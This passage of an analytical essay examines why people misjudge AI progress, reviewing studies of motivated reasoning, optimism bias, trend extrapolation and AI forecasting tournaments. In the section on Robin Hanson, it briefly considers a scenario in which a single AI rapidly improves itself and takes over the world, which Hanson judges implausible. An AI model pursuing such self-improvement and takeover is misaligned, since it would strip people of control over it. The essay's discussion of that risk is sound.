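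Other critics, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accept that AI's effects may be gradual at first but deny that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. This objection is sound, though limited, because the early part of a fast exponential can look just like the early part of a slow one. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, instead criticize writers on superintelligence for treating it as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

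By November 2026 the disagreement was clearly not about whether AI was improving. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to determine how quickly AI changes society. They criticise people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and use the obstacles to keep AI out.

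In medicine, for example, some technologists say that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the trials, but ask whether regulators could make testing faster, perhaps with some of it done in computer simulations. AI's effect on medicine therefore depends partly on what regulators decide, so it can't be forecast from trends in AI capability alone.

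### Which evidence on adoption would decide it

Both sides can explain a survey finding that many people use AI a little. The measurements below would better distinguish between their views, especially if researchers repeated them every few months.

| Measurement | If slow diffusion sets the pace | If the fastest users set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working hours spent using AI | Rises slowly, even as models improve | Rises quickly after each improvement |
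| Important decisions taken on AI's word, without a check | Stay rare where people are liable for mistakes | Become common before the rules change |
| Fate of cautious organisations | They keep their customers | They lose them to rivals that use AI more |
| Effect of AI on the speed of AI research | Small, because other work holds it back | Large, and growing with each model |

The first measurement, the share of the nation's working hours spent using AI, is the easiest to make but the least decisive. That share could be only 3 per cent while AI transforms research at a few companies, which a national average would not show. It could also reach 30 per cent with people using AI mostly to write unnecessary emails.

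The second would settle much of the argument about carelessness. Researchers would have to compare what AI advised with what the doctor, lawyer or official then did, and find out whether anyone had checked the advice. Surveying doctors only on whether they use ChatGPT cannot show this.

The fourth matters most to the warnings, since the AI Futures Project's forecast could come true even if most of the economy barely changed. Kapoor and colleagues have begun to test whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve. So far, expert reviewers have unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. But an agent that cannot write a good paper by itself may still save researchers a lot of time, so outsiders would also need to know how quickly the companies' research moves with and without AI.

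## Resisting unwelcome conclusions

A person can follow the argument from today's AI to its effects on society and still reject the conclusion, sometimes for a good reason and sometimes just because they dislike it. A saver who works out that her pension will run out when she is 79 may decide that the calculator's estimate is too low, though she would have trusted an estimate of 95.

Resisting a conclusion because it is unwelcome is a form of motivated reasoning. Meikle blamed this, along with exponential growth bias, for people's misjudgment of AI. Meikle took the idea from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who argued in 1990 that people want to be accurate but also want to reach the conclusions they prefer. In the University of Kansas press release, Meikle gives the example of someone with a 40 per cent lifetime risk of cancer who estimates it at 20 per cent because they have been healthy so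 far and don't want the disease.

People with exponential growth bias miscalculate, so showing them the right number should help. In motivated reasoning, people reject the number even after seeing it. An experimenter can therefore test for motivated reasoning by giving people the correct result and asking whether they believe it. It is hard, however, to rule out that people who reject the result have a good reason to.

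### Overtaking humans and overtaking chimpanzees

In Study 4, Meikle had 802 people make a forecast without telling them where it would lead. Some compared computers with humans, and others with chimpanzees. They first said which was more intelligent, and whether by a factor of a hundred, a thousand or a million. They then chose whether computers were improving by 1, 25, 50, 100 or 250 per cent a year. Meikle projected their answers 50 years ahead, showed them the result and asked how much they agreed with it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who said humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and chose 50 per cent growth saw a forecast that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans.

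Average agreement was 4.29 in the human version and 4.54 in the chimpanzee version. The difference is small. A randomly chosen person from the chimpanzee group would agree more strongly than one from the human group only about 54 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

Those averages include people whose answers did not imply that computers would overtake anyone. At 1 per cent a year, computers become only 1.6 times as intelligent in 50 years, so humans who start 100 times ahead are still about 60 times ahead. At 50 per cent or more, computers overtake humans from every starting point Meikle offered. Among the 318 people who chose these faster rates, agreement averaged 4.31 for humans and 4.89 for chimpanzees. If those people were split about evenly between the two versions, the other 484 averaged about 4.3 in both. Almost all the difference therefore came from people whose answers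 implied that computers would far surpass humans or chimpanzees, as Meikle had predicted.

But people may also have found it easier to believe that computers would overtake chimpanzees because chimpanzees are less intelligent. Someone with no feelings about the matter would give the same answers. Meikle raised another difficulty, which is that participants may not have thought animal and computer intelligence belong on one scale.

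The numbers were often absurd. Growth of 250 per cent a year for 50 years multiplies a quantity by more than a billion billion billion. People who reject such a result may have realised that they chose too high a rate, which is sound reasoning. Or they may stand by the rate but doubt that it will last, since Meikle asked only how fast computers become more intelligent each year and then assumed that this pace would hold for half a century. Low agreement is therefore a poor sign of denial. The absurdity doesn't explain why the two groups differed, because both saw enormous numbers. Agreement was not especially low either, since even the group whose results showed computers far surpassing humans averaged slightly above 4, the midpoint of the scale.

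### Adding good or bad consequences

Study 5 tested the effect of desirability more directly. Meikle gave 639 people four forecasts in a neutral, beneficial or harmful version. Before rating each one, participants wrote a paragraph about how they would feel if it came true.

| Neutral forecast | Beneficial version adds | Harmful version adds |
|---|---|---|
| By 2060, computers can do most of the tasks people do today | People are free to pursue their passions | Mass unemployment |
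| By 2040, all cars drive themselves | Passengers can sleep, eat or watch films | People may no longer drive |
| By 2080, computers far surpass people in every way | Computers can solve problems such as world hunger | Computers can govern people |
| By 2080, robots form meaningful relationships with people | Robots keep lonely people company | Robots partly replace human friends |

Average agreement was 4.16 for the neutral versions, 4.15 for the beneficial ones and 3.66 for the harmful ones. Participants' self-reported general optimism made no significant difference to their ratings.

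The harmful versions add a claim of harm to the neutral ones, so a careful reader should find them less likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that computers will be able to do most human tasks by 2060, and a 50 per cent chance that this would cause mass unemployment. They should give the harmful version a probability of 30 per cent. They might lower the 50 per cent figure if they expect displaced workers to find new jobs, as workers often have after earlier waves of automation.

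Meikle could reply that the beneficial versions also add a claim, yet people believed them as readily as the neutral ones. Perhaps wishful thinking offset the doubt that an extra claim should add. But some of the benefits follow almost automatically. A passenger in a self-driving car can watch a film, whereas governments would have to pass a law to stop people driving. The forecast about robot friends allows the fairest comparison because both endings are modest, but Meikle reported only the average of all four forecasts.

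In Study 6, Meikle tested whether people resist fast growth most when they dislike its results. The 909 participants read an estimate that computers would affect 50,000 of the 125 million jobs in the United States by 2018, and that the number would then rise by 50,000 jobs, 10 per cent or 50 per cent a year. Some read that computers would help people do these jobs, and others read that computers would replace those people. Participants spent three minutes writing about the good or bad side of such a world. They then rated one of two predictions for a given year, either that computers would help with essentially all jobs and bring prosperity and time for hobbies, or that computers would replace people in essentially all jobs and bring unemployment and poverty.

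People agreed more with the welcome statement (4.09) than with the unwelcome one (3.48). Again, the unwelcome statement is the stronger claim, because a computer that takes every job is a much bigger change than one that helps with every job. Office workers already had computers to help them in 2017.

Participants also agreed less when growth was 50 per cent a year (3.63) than when it was a steady 50,000 jobs a year (3.99). The deadlines, rather than bias, could explain this. The deadline was 2055 for the fastest growth and 4516 for steady growth, and a change is at least as likely to happen by the later date. The 2055 date was also wrong, since 50,000 jobs growing by 50 per cent a year would pass 125 million in 2038.

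Meikle found no interaction between desirability and growth rate, meaning that the gap between the welcome and unwelcome statements was not reliably wider when growth was faster. He suggested that a larger sample might have revealed one, but Study 6 provides no evidence that disliking an outcome makes people worse at projecting growth.

Meikle and Bonner published a six-page article on this research, *Unaware and Unaccepting*, in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* in 2024. It reports two experiments with several hundred participants, according to the University of Kansas. The article kept both of the dissertation's main claims, that people underestimate AI and that they reject unwelcome implications even when they predicted the growth rate themselves, as in Study 4. One question asked people to imagine AI matching human intelligence in 20 years and say how positive they felt about that future.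 This question is useful because in Study 4 Meikle had only presumed that people would dislike the idea of computers surpassing humans.

### Misreading a table about AI

Disbelief is easier to interpret when the question has a right answer. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,692 and 2,464 German adults. The researchers first measured participants' attitudes to AI, then showed them small tables of invented results and asked which of two systems had done better. One table compared residents' satisfaction with how their parking permits were handled.

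| Who handled the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| AI | 202 | 41 | 83% |

Participants did not see the last column, so they had to compare the proportions themselves. The clerks had more satisfied customers, but a larger share of the AI's customers were satisfied. Other participants saw the figures swapped, which made the clerks the right answer. A control group saw the same figures labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B".

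In the control group, attitudes to AI made no difference to whether people chose the right answer. But when the table mentioned AI, people whose attitudes strongly favoured the right answer were about 20 percentage points more likely than the control group to choose it, and people whose attitudes strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. Hemesath and Tepe found a similar pattern with safety tests of self-driving cars. With predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend, an unwelcome answer made people less accurate, but a welcome one did not make them more accurate. Wanting stricter regulation of AI made little difference except in the prison case, so people's feelings about AI mattered more than their politics.

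This is better evidence than Meikle's because the numbers were the same and only the labels changed. But it doesn't quite show people understanding a result and then rejecting it. In the parking experiment, participants chose the right answer only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. Many of them probably picked whichever answer sounded right without comparing the proportions. If so, they relied on their attitudes because they hadn't worked out the answer, and a clearer table might have removed much of the effect. Participants did better with the cars (66 per cent) and the prisoners (61 per cent), but their attitudes still affected their answers.

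Hemesath and Tepe also consider whether such behaviour can be reasonable. A person may sensibly suspect a report that contradicts everything they have heard about AI. That could justify remaining sceptical about AI, but it doesn't justify misreading the table, because the question was only about what the figures showed.

People who liked AI misread tables in which humans did better, and people who disliked AI misread tables in which AI did better. So motivated reasoning doesn't necessarily make the public as a whole underrate AI. But it may lead someone who dislikes AI to underrate what it can do, and that person may be the last to notice when it becomes good enough to take their job.

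Evidence from outside AI also suggests that people find intellectual excuses for rejecting what upsets them. *Morally offensive scientific findings* (Clark, 2026) reports five experiments with 7,040 people, using research summaries that differed only in how morally welcome the conclusion was. Participants who took offence were more likely to call the writing incomprehensible or to deny that science could answer the question. But Clark studied moral offence, and a forecast of mass unemployment may frighten people without offending them.

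### Expecting AI to affect somebody else

People may accept a bad forecast for society but think it won't apply to them. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein reported that people rated their own chances of many misfortunes as below average, a tendency called optimism bias. Later research by Tali Sharot suggested that this bias could last because people take in good news about their own prospects more readily than bad news.

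It is hard to tell whether a group is being too optimistic, because most people can truly have a below-average risk. Suppose that in a village of 100 people, ten have a 60 per cent risk of some disease and the other 90 have a 5 per cent risk. The average risk is 10.5 per cent, so those 90 are right to say that theirs is lower.

Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, applies this objection to AI and jobs. Ford analysed a Pew survey of about 5,100 American workers from December 2022. About 71 per cent expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, but only 40 per cent expected a major impact on themselves. We can't call this difference a bias without knowing how much AI will affect each of them. The answers Ford analysed also show only how large an impact people expected, so some who expected a major one may have been looking forward to it.

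Ford instead compared people who used AI several times a day or more with everyone else. If motivated reasoning keeps workers calm, heavy users should be the most likely to reassure themselves, since they have the most to fear and have seen many of AI's mistakes. Those who worry about workers in general should then be less likely than lighter users with the same worry to fear for their own jobs. Ford found the opposite. Among lighter users, people who expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general were about 40 percentage points more likely than the rest to expect a major impact on themselves. Among heavy users, the difference was about 50 points. Ford concludes that using AI makes it easier for people to imagine its effects on their own work.

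That is evidence against motivated reasoning as the main explanation, though both processes could be at work, with the second stronger. Ford adjusted for industry, income, education and other traits, but people whose work is especially exposed to AI may both use it more and have better reason to expect an impact. The survey also took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, so few heavy users can have meant that they used a chatbot all day.

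### Looking for denial

Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026), in *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, looked for people who deny the risks of AI and found few. They interviewed 13 people from a range of professions, who each read a story about a discriminatory algorithm, a leak of personal data or a blackout caused by AI, followed by a related newspaper headline. Most already knew about risks such as job losses and manipulation, but put them out of mind because they felt they could do nothing about them. One asked, "Why expend the effort?" A few were confident that their own jobs were safe.

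The stories also made participants more worried. On a ten-point scale, average agreement that AI is good for humanity fell from 4.67 to 3.33 after the story, and support for stricter regulation rose from 8.25 to 9.42. The study had 13 participants, no control group and only frightening stories, so we can conclude little about the public from it. But it suggests that someone who shrugs at a warning may fully believe it rather than deny it, and surveys could easily miss this.

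Larger experiments have produced conflicting evidence about how readily people change their minds. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people different dates for the arrival of AI that could threaten jobs. Those told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant date, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Menon and Zhang conclude that beliefs about automation are hard to change. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but people may also have doubted a short survey text's prediction of when human-level AI would arrive.

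Neuroscience News describes three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in which headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk made readers more concerned about catastrophe, though they remained much more worried about the harm AI does now. If people simply shut out unwelcome ideas, an idea as unwelcome as catastrophe should have had no effect.

Emslie (2025) argues that people avoid warnings of extinction partly because they don't like thinking about death. In tests with 1,063 people, messages about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, and messages about jobs and children had the most. But losing a job or seeing a child harmed is also very unwelcome, so unpleasantness alone can't explain the difference. People may also have been convinced by a message that didn't move them to act.

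AI developers may have stronger motives than the public to misjudge AI. Meikle suggested that experts' forecasts of machine intelligence might be too optimistic because many of them were working on the problem. *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, an excerpt cut from a 2018 research agenda, adds that developers may come to think a system is safe because they have spent so long with it. It bases this on the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar, which a review of 208 experiments found to be reliable. Those experiments didn't test decisions about releasing powerful AI systems, so applying the effect to developers is a guess.

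### Fear of AI as fear of change

People can also be too ready to believe that a new technology will end badly. *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk* acknowledges that overestimating the risks would deprive humanity of the benefits, but sets the problem aside because AI researchers seemed well funded and generally optimistic. The economist Robin Hanson takes the problem much more seriously, and argued in 2023 that most fear of AI is really fear of the future.

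In Hanson's experience, most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in plausible detail, and then they become deeply uncomfortable. They usually reassure themselves that it is all science fiction. ChatGPT made that harder by letting them talk to a machine that seemed almost human. Hanson agrees with Meikle that people dismiss futures they dislike, but he thinks this has often been a good thing, because people who understood what was coming would probably have voted against most of the changes of the past, including the good ones.

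Hanson's argument about AI starts from the fear that machines will not share human values. He points out that cultures have changed enormously over the past 100,000 years, at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to increase more than 50-fold in the next century or so. If it does, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours even without AI, and they may hold power while we are still alive. Hanson thinks people who accept this prospect but dread machines with strange values have not explained why the machines are so much worse.

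One answer is that our descendants would still be human, whereas an AI might kill everyone. Hanson considers the scenario in which a single AI rapidly improves itself and takes over the world, but finds such speed implausible. So the disagreement is about how fast AI could improve and how much power one system could gain. Asking why people are afraid can't settle this, because someone who fears AI because they fear all change may still be right that it is dangerous.

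Hanson's argument has mixed support as an account of what people believe. The Germans who disliked AI were too ready to conclude that it had performed badly, as we might expect if unease makes people credulous. But Meikle's participants were less willing to believe harmful forecasts than beneficial ones, even after spending three minutes writing about the harm. Hanson could fairly reply that Meikle's one-sentence forecasts lacked the plausible detail that frightens people. The 13 people who read detailed stories did become more worried, but that could also be because the stories gave them good reasons to worry.

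Researchers could test Hanson's explanation by asking the same people about AI and about other large changes, such as the genetic engineering of humans, which Hanson says the public has also resisted. If fear of change explains fear of AI, the people who fear AI most should tend to oppose the other changes too. One of Hanson's readers offered themselves as a counterexample, saying that they and many of their friends welcome new technology in general but think superhuman AI could wipe out humanity.

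## How trend extrapolation has fared

People who reject a forecast because it frightens them may still be right. Whether they are usually right depends on how often trends continue. Enough dated predictions survive from the 1960s onwards to check this.

### Trends that outran the experts

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later chairman of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. He predicted ten more doublings by 1975, from about 60 components to 65,000, and by his own later account the industry managed about nine. Moore then expected a doubling every two years, and chipmakers kept roughly to that pace for decades. Meikle notes that a dollar bought one transistor in 1968 and ten million in 2002, a doubling about every 18 months.

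The scientists who set out in 1990 to read the human genome gave themselves 15 years. By Meikle's account, they had read a ten-thousandth of it in the previous year, so at that pace the job would have taken 10,000 years. They expected their equipment to get much faster, and they finished in 13 years.

Energy experts greatly underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way et al., 2022) collected 2,905 projections of the yearly fall in the cost of solar installations between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 per cent, and none reached 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year. An installation that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 under the average projection and more than $54 under the fastest projected decline, but it actually cost about $20. The price of solar panels had been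 falling by roughly 10 per cent a year for decades, and extending that trend would have given a figure of about $35.

### Trends that stopped

The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 300 kilometres an hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 950. Had speeds kept growing at that rate, airliners would have reached 30,000 kilometres an hour by 2024, which is faster than a satellite in low orbit. Today's airliners are no faster than the 707. Engineers did build a faster airliner, Concorde, which carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it burned too much fuel, and its sonic boom kept it from flying supersonically over most land.

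| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Components on a chip in 1975 (Moore, 1965) | 65,000 | About 32,000 |
| Cost of a solar installation in 2020, if $100 in 2010 (average projection) | $77 | About $20 |
| Supersonic airliners in 1990 (US aviation regulator, 1960s) | 500 | Fewer than 15 |
| US nuclear reactors in 2000 (US Atomic Energy Commission, early 1970s) | 1,000 | 104 |
| Deaths from starvation in the 1970s (Paul Ehrlich, 1968) | Hundreds of millions | A few million |

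The nuclear forecasters assumed that demand for electricity would keep doubling every decade and that reactors would get cheaper. Demand slowed after the oil shock of 1973, reactors became more expensive, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 turned many Americans against nuclear power.

Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*, extended the trend in world population but not the trend in crop yields. Population growth was then close to its fastest ever. At 2.1 per cent a year, the population would have reached about 11 billion by 2024, when the true figure was about 8 billion. Leaving out yields was the larger mistake, because farmers were already getting more grain from each hectare every year, and world yields have roughly tripled since 1961. People often cite Ehrlich as a warning against extrapolation, but he would have done better if he had extended the yield trend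 as well.

### Tests on many technologies at once

Famous hits and misses don't show how often extrapolation works. In 2002 the researcher Richard Albright checked 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half had arrived by the end of the century, but about 80 per cent had in computing and communications, the fields with the clearest long-running trends.

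The economists J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond ran a stricter test in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They took cost records for 53 technologies, chose various past dates, and extended the trend from the years before each date. They then compared these forecasts with actual costs up to 20 years later.

Their model assumes that the logarithm of a cost falls by the same average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock of typical size K. A forecaster who has m years of data and looks τ years ahead can go wrong in two ways. Shocks will accumulate in the coming years, and the forecaster may also have misjudged the average rate, an error that grows with every year of the forecast. In the simplest version, where one year's shock does not affect the next, these add up to:

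variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The table illustrates this for a typical shock of 10 per cent a year. A value of 1.6 means the true cost will typically lie within a factor of 1.6 of the forecast.

| Length of record | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 30 years | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

If a cost falls by 10 per cent a year, it drops about eightfold in 20 years, so a forecast that may be out by a factor of two is still useful. Farmer and Lafond found that the errors in their historical tests fitted a slightly more elaborate version of this formula well. But they left out technologies that had shown no clear improvement, and decades of cost data rarely exist for products that failed. Their result applies to technologies that have already improved steadily for some time, and is little help in predicting whether a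 young one will.

Experts do not seem to forecast better than simple trend extrapolation. Meng and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts of 2019 energy costs and found that statistical methods generally beat expert judgment. Nearly all forecasts of both kinds underestimated progress.

### Why the ceiling is hard to see

The early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its limit. If a quantity x is heading for a ceiling L, and grows at a rate r when it is very small, then:

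growth rate = r × (1 − x/L)

When a technology following a logistic curve reaches 1 per cent of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only a hundredth, too little to detect in ordinary data. By 10 per cent of the ceiling, the rate has fallen by a tenth, and only about three more doublings are possible.

Suppose two quantities start at 1 and at first double at each step, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other 10,000. After six steps they are at 60 and 64, so a small measurement error would hide the difference. After 14 steps they are at 943 and 6,210. A forecaster who waits until the curve visibly bends will know the ceiling, but by then most of the growth is over.

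It also matters which quantity the forecaster extends. Around 2000 Intel expected its processors to reach clock speeds of 10 gigahertz within about a decade, but speeds stuck at around 4 gigahertz from the mid-2000s because faster chips overheated. The number of transistors kept rising, and designers used them to put several processors on one chip. A forecaster who had extended the transistor count instead of the clock speed would have been roughly right, even without knowing how the industry would manage it.

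### AI forecasts that were too cautious

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prizes for predicting how AI would do on four standard tests. The best system could then solve about 7 per cent of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7 per cent, and forecasters expected AI to solve about half the problems by 2025, but a Google system solved 50.3 per cent in June 2022. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, forecasters expected 57.1 per cent and the result was 67.5. They overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool a computer, expecting 70.4 per cent when the best system got 66.6.

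MATH was only a few months old when the contest began, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. After the first year's results, Steinhardt made his own forecasts of scores on the two language tests for June 2023. He and the forecasting site Metaculus did best, and both gave sensible margins of error, while the contest's original forecasters again underestimated progress on MMLU.

A larger tournament in 2022 produced the same pattern. Its 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given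 it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. A year later several systems got a perfect score, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Across the Olympiad and three AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not consistently underrate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

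Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat either a formula that continued the current trend or one that assumed nothing would change. Many questions concerned rare events or quantities that move slowly, and on those a person who expects no change will do well. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

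By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had adjusted their expectations. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey of 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
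| RE-Bench: AI research problems (expert level = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021, though some participants had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced a new model that raised the best FrontierMath score to 24 per cent. Some of those who underestimated the hacking score had not extended the trend, and had reasoned only that the test looked hard. Others thought that companies would not disclose a high score.

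Even this group badly underestimated revenue. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them a partly outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Their forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold.

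In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a standing panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public (*Introducing LEAP*). In April and May 2026 the panel forecast AI's time horizon under a stricter standard, which requires a model to succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of half. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting figure of 1.5 hours and a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year. A new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The experts' forecast is almost exactly what a doubling time of seven months would give, so they may have extended a trend correctly but chosen the older, slower one.

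They stopped extending the trend when forecasting further ahead. Their median date for a time horizon of eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so they expected the doubling time to lengthen from months to roughly three years. Superforecasters predicted 2028. Even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027.

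### AI forecasts that came too early

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, warn that AI's capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, which leaves safety measures behind. That fits mathematics and programming, but many forecasts have also predicted advances in AI too early. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology.

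Company leaders have made similar mistakes about general intelligence. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In April 2026 the best model measured could still complete software tasks with 80 per cent reliability only when they were no longer than about an hour and a half.

Forecasters sometimes overlooked limits they could have seen. Many expected SWE-bench scores to approach 90 per cent, because benchmark scores usually get close to the maximum quickly once they start climbing, but progress slowed near 80 per cent. On RE-Bench, some forecast scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculates is the highest possible score.

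Some forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys predicted progress too late, and others too early. In 2016, AI researchers expected machines to write a good school essay by 2026 and to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022. ChatGPT could write such an essay in 2022, but no robot could yet fold laundry that well.

### The moving date of human-level AI

Those surveys have repeatedly asked researchers when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), give the years by which the combined answers put the chance at 50 per cent:

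| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between those last two. Researchers who had been projecting AI's progress from its trend should not have needed to revise their forecasts so much after a single year, so many of them had probably not expected systems like ChatGPT so soon.

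The wording of the question affected forecasts even more than that year of progress. Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers in which year the chance of human-level AI would reach 50 per cent, and the other half how likely it was by particular years. The first group put it 17 years away and the second 34. Researchers also expected machines to take about 70 years longer to master every occupation than every task, although an occupation consists of tasks. Both surveys used the same mixture of wordings, so the 13-year shift is real, but the 2047 forecast is imprecise.

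Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power have also moved to earlier dates. They think the agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence for those dates. But the methods are less independent than they look, since the forecasters had all seen the same new AI models. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that too few such forecasts have come due to show which method works best.

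The institute's panel gives later dates than the markets. In spring 2026 its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050. The definition required AI to outperform a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

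In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. More recent forecast dates fit this pattern, since 2047 was 24 years away in 2023 and 2050 was 24 years away in 2026. That may be a coincidence, but forecasts are not getting closer to being right if the predicted date moves back as time passes.

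### Lay people against experts

Meikle expected lay people to give later dates for AI milestones than experts would. In Study 2, he asked 388 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk questions that other researchers had put to AI specialists. Some forecast when machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. Others forecast when a computer would pass for human in an hour of typed conversation (a Turing test).

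| Chance of having happened | Professions: lay people | Professions: experts | Turing test: lay people | Turing test: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2021 | 2022 | 2020 | 2020 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2045 | 2030 | 2040 |
| 90% | 2055 | 2075 | 2050 | 2075 |

Lay people always gave the same date as the experts or an earlier one, which contradicted Meikle's hypothesis. The comparison is rough, because the experts had answered in 2009 and around 2013, before several of AI's most publicised successes. Only 21 experts had answered the Turing test question, and all had attended a conference on human-level AI, so they were probably more optimistic than most of their colleagues. The lay date for the Turing test now looks better than the experts'. Jones and Bergen (2025) found that people took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute tests, though an hour-long test would be harder to pass.

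Meikle's other comparison matched his expectations. In a pilot study, 100 lay people gave a median date of 2055 for self-driving cars to cover 90 per cent of the miles driven in the United States. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, told Meikle that it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030, and called himself more pessimistic than most experts. Meikle presented the gap as a sign that lay people would be surprised.

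So far, the lay people's forecasts have been more accurate. By September 2025 Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven a total of about 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel. That is about 0.004 per cent of the more than 3 trillion miles Americans drive in a year. The 2025 date was wrong, and 2030 is almost certainly wrong too, because Americans replace their cars slowly (the average one is more than 12 years old). Even experts on the institute's panel expect self-driving cars to make only 20 per cent of ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27 per cent in late 2024.

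Other surveys confirm that lay people do not always expect AI later than experts do. In a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, the median American gave a 54 per cent chance that machines would outdo people at almost all economically relevant tasks within ten years. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public on when AI would have experiences of its own, such as feeling pain. The median member of the public gave a 30 per cent chance by 2034, and the median researcher gave 25 per cent. For 2100, the public's median was lower than the researchers', at 60 per cent compared with 70. The public was also more inclined to say that it would never happen.

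On measurable quantities, however, the public usually expects less progress than experts do. In *Introducing LEAP*, lay forecasts implied less progress than expert forecasts in 71 per cent of comparisons, and more in 21 per cent. For example, the public expected AI to assist with 10 per cent of American working hours in 2030, while the experts expected 18 per cent. The public may answer the two kinds of question differently because people asked when machines will match humans can draw on films and headlines, whereas people asked about working hours start from a small number and add a little to it.

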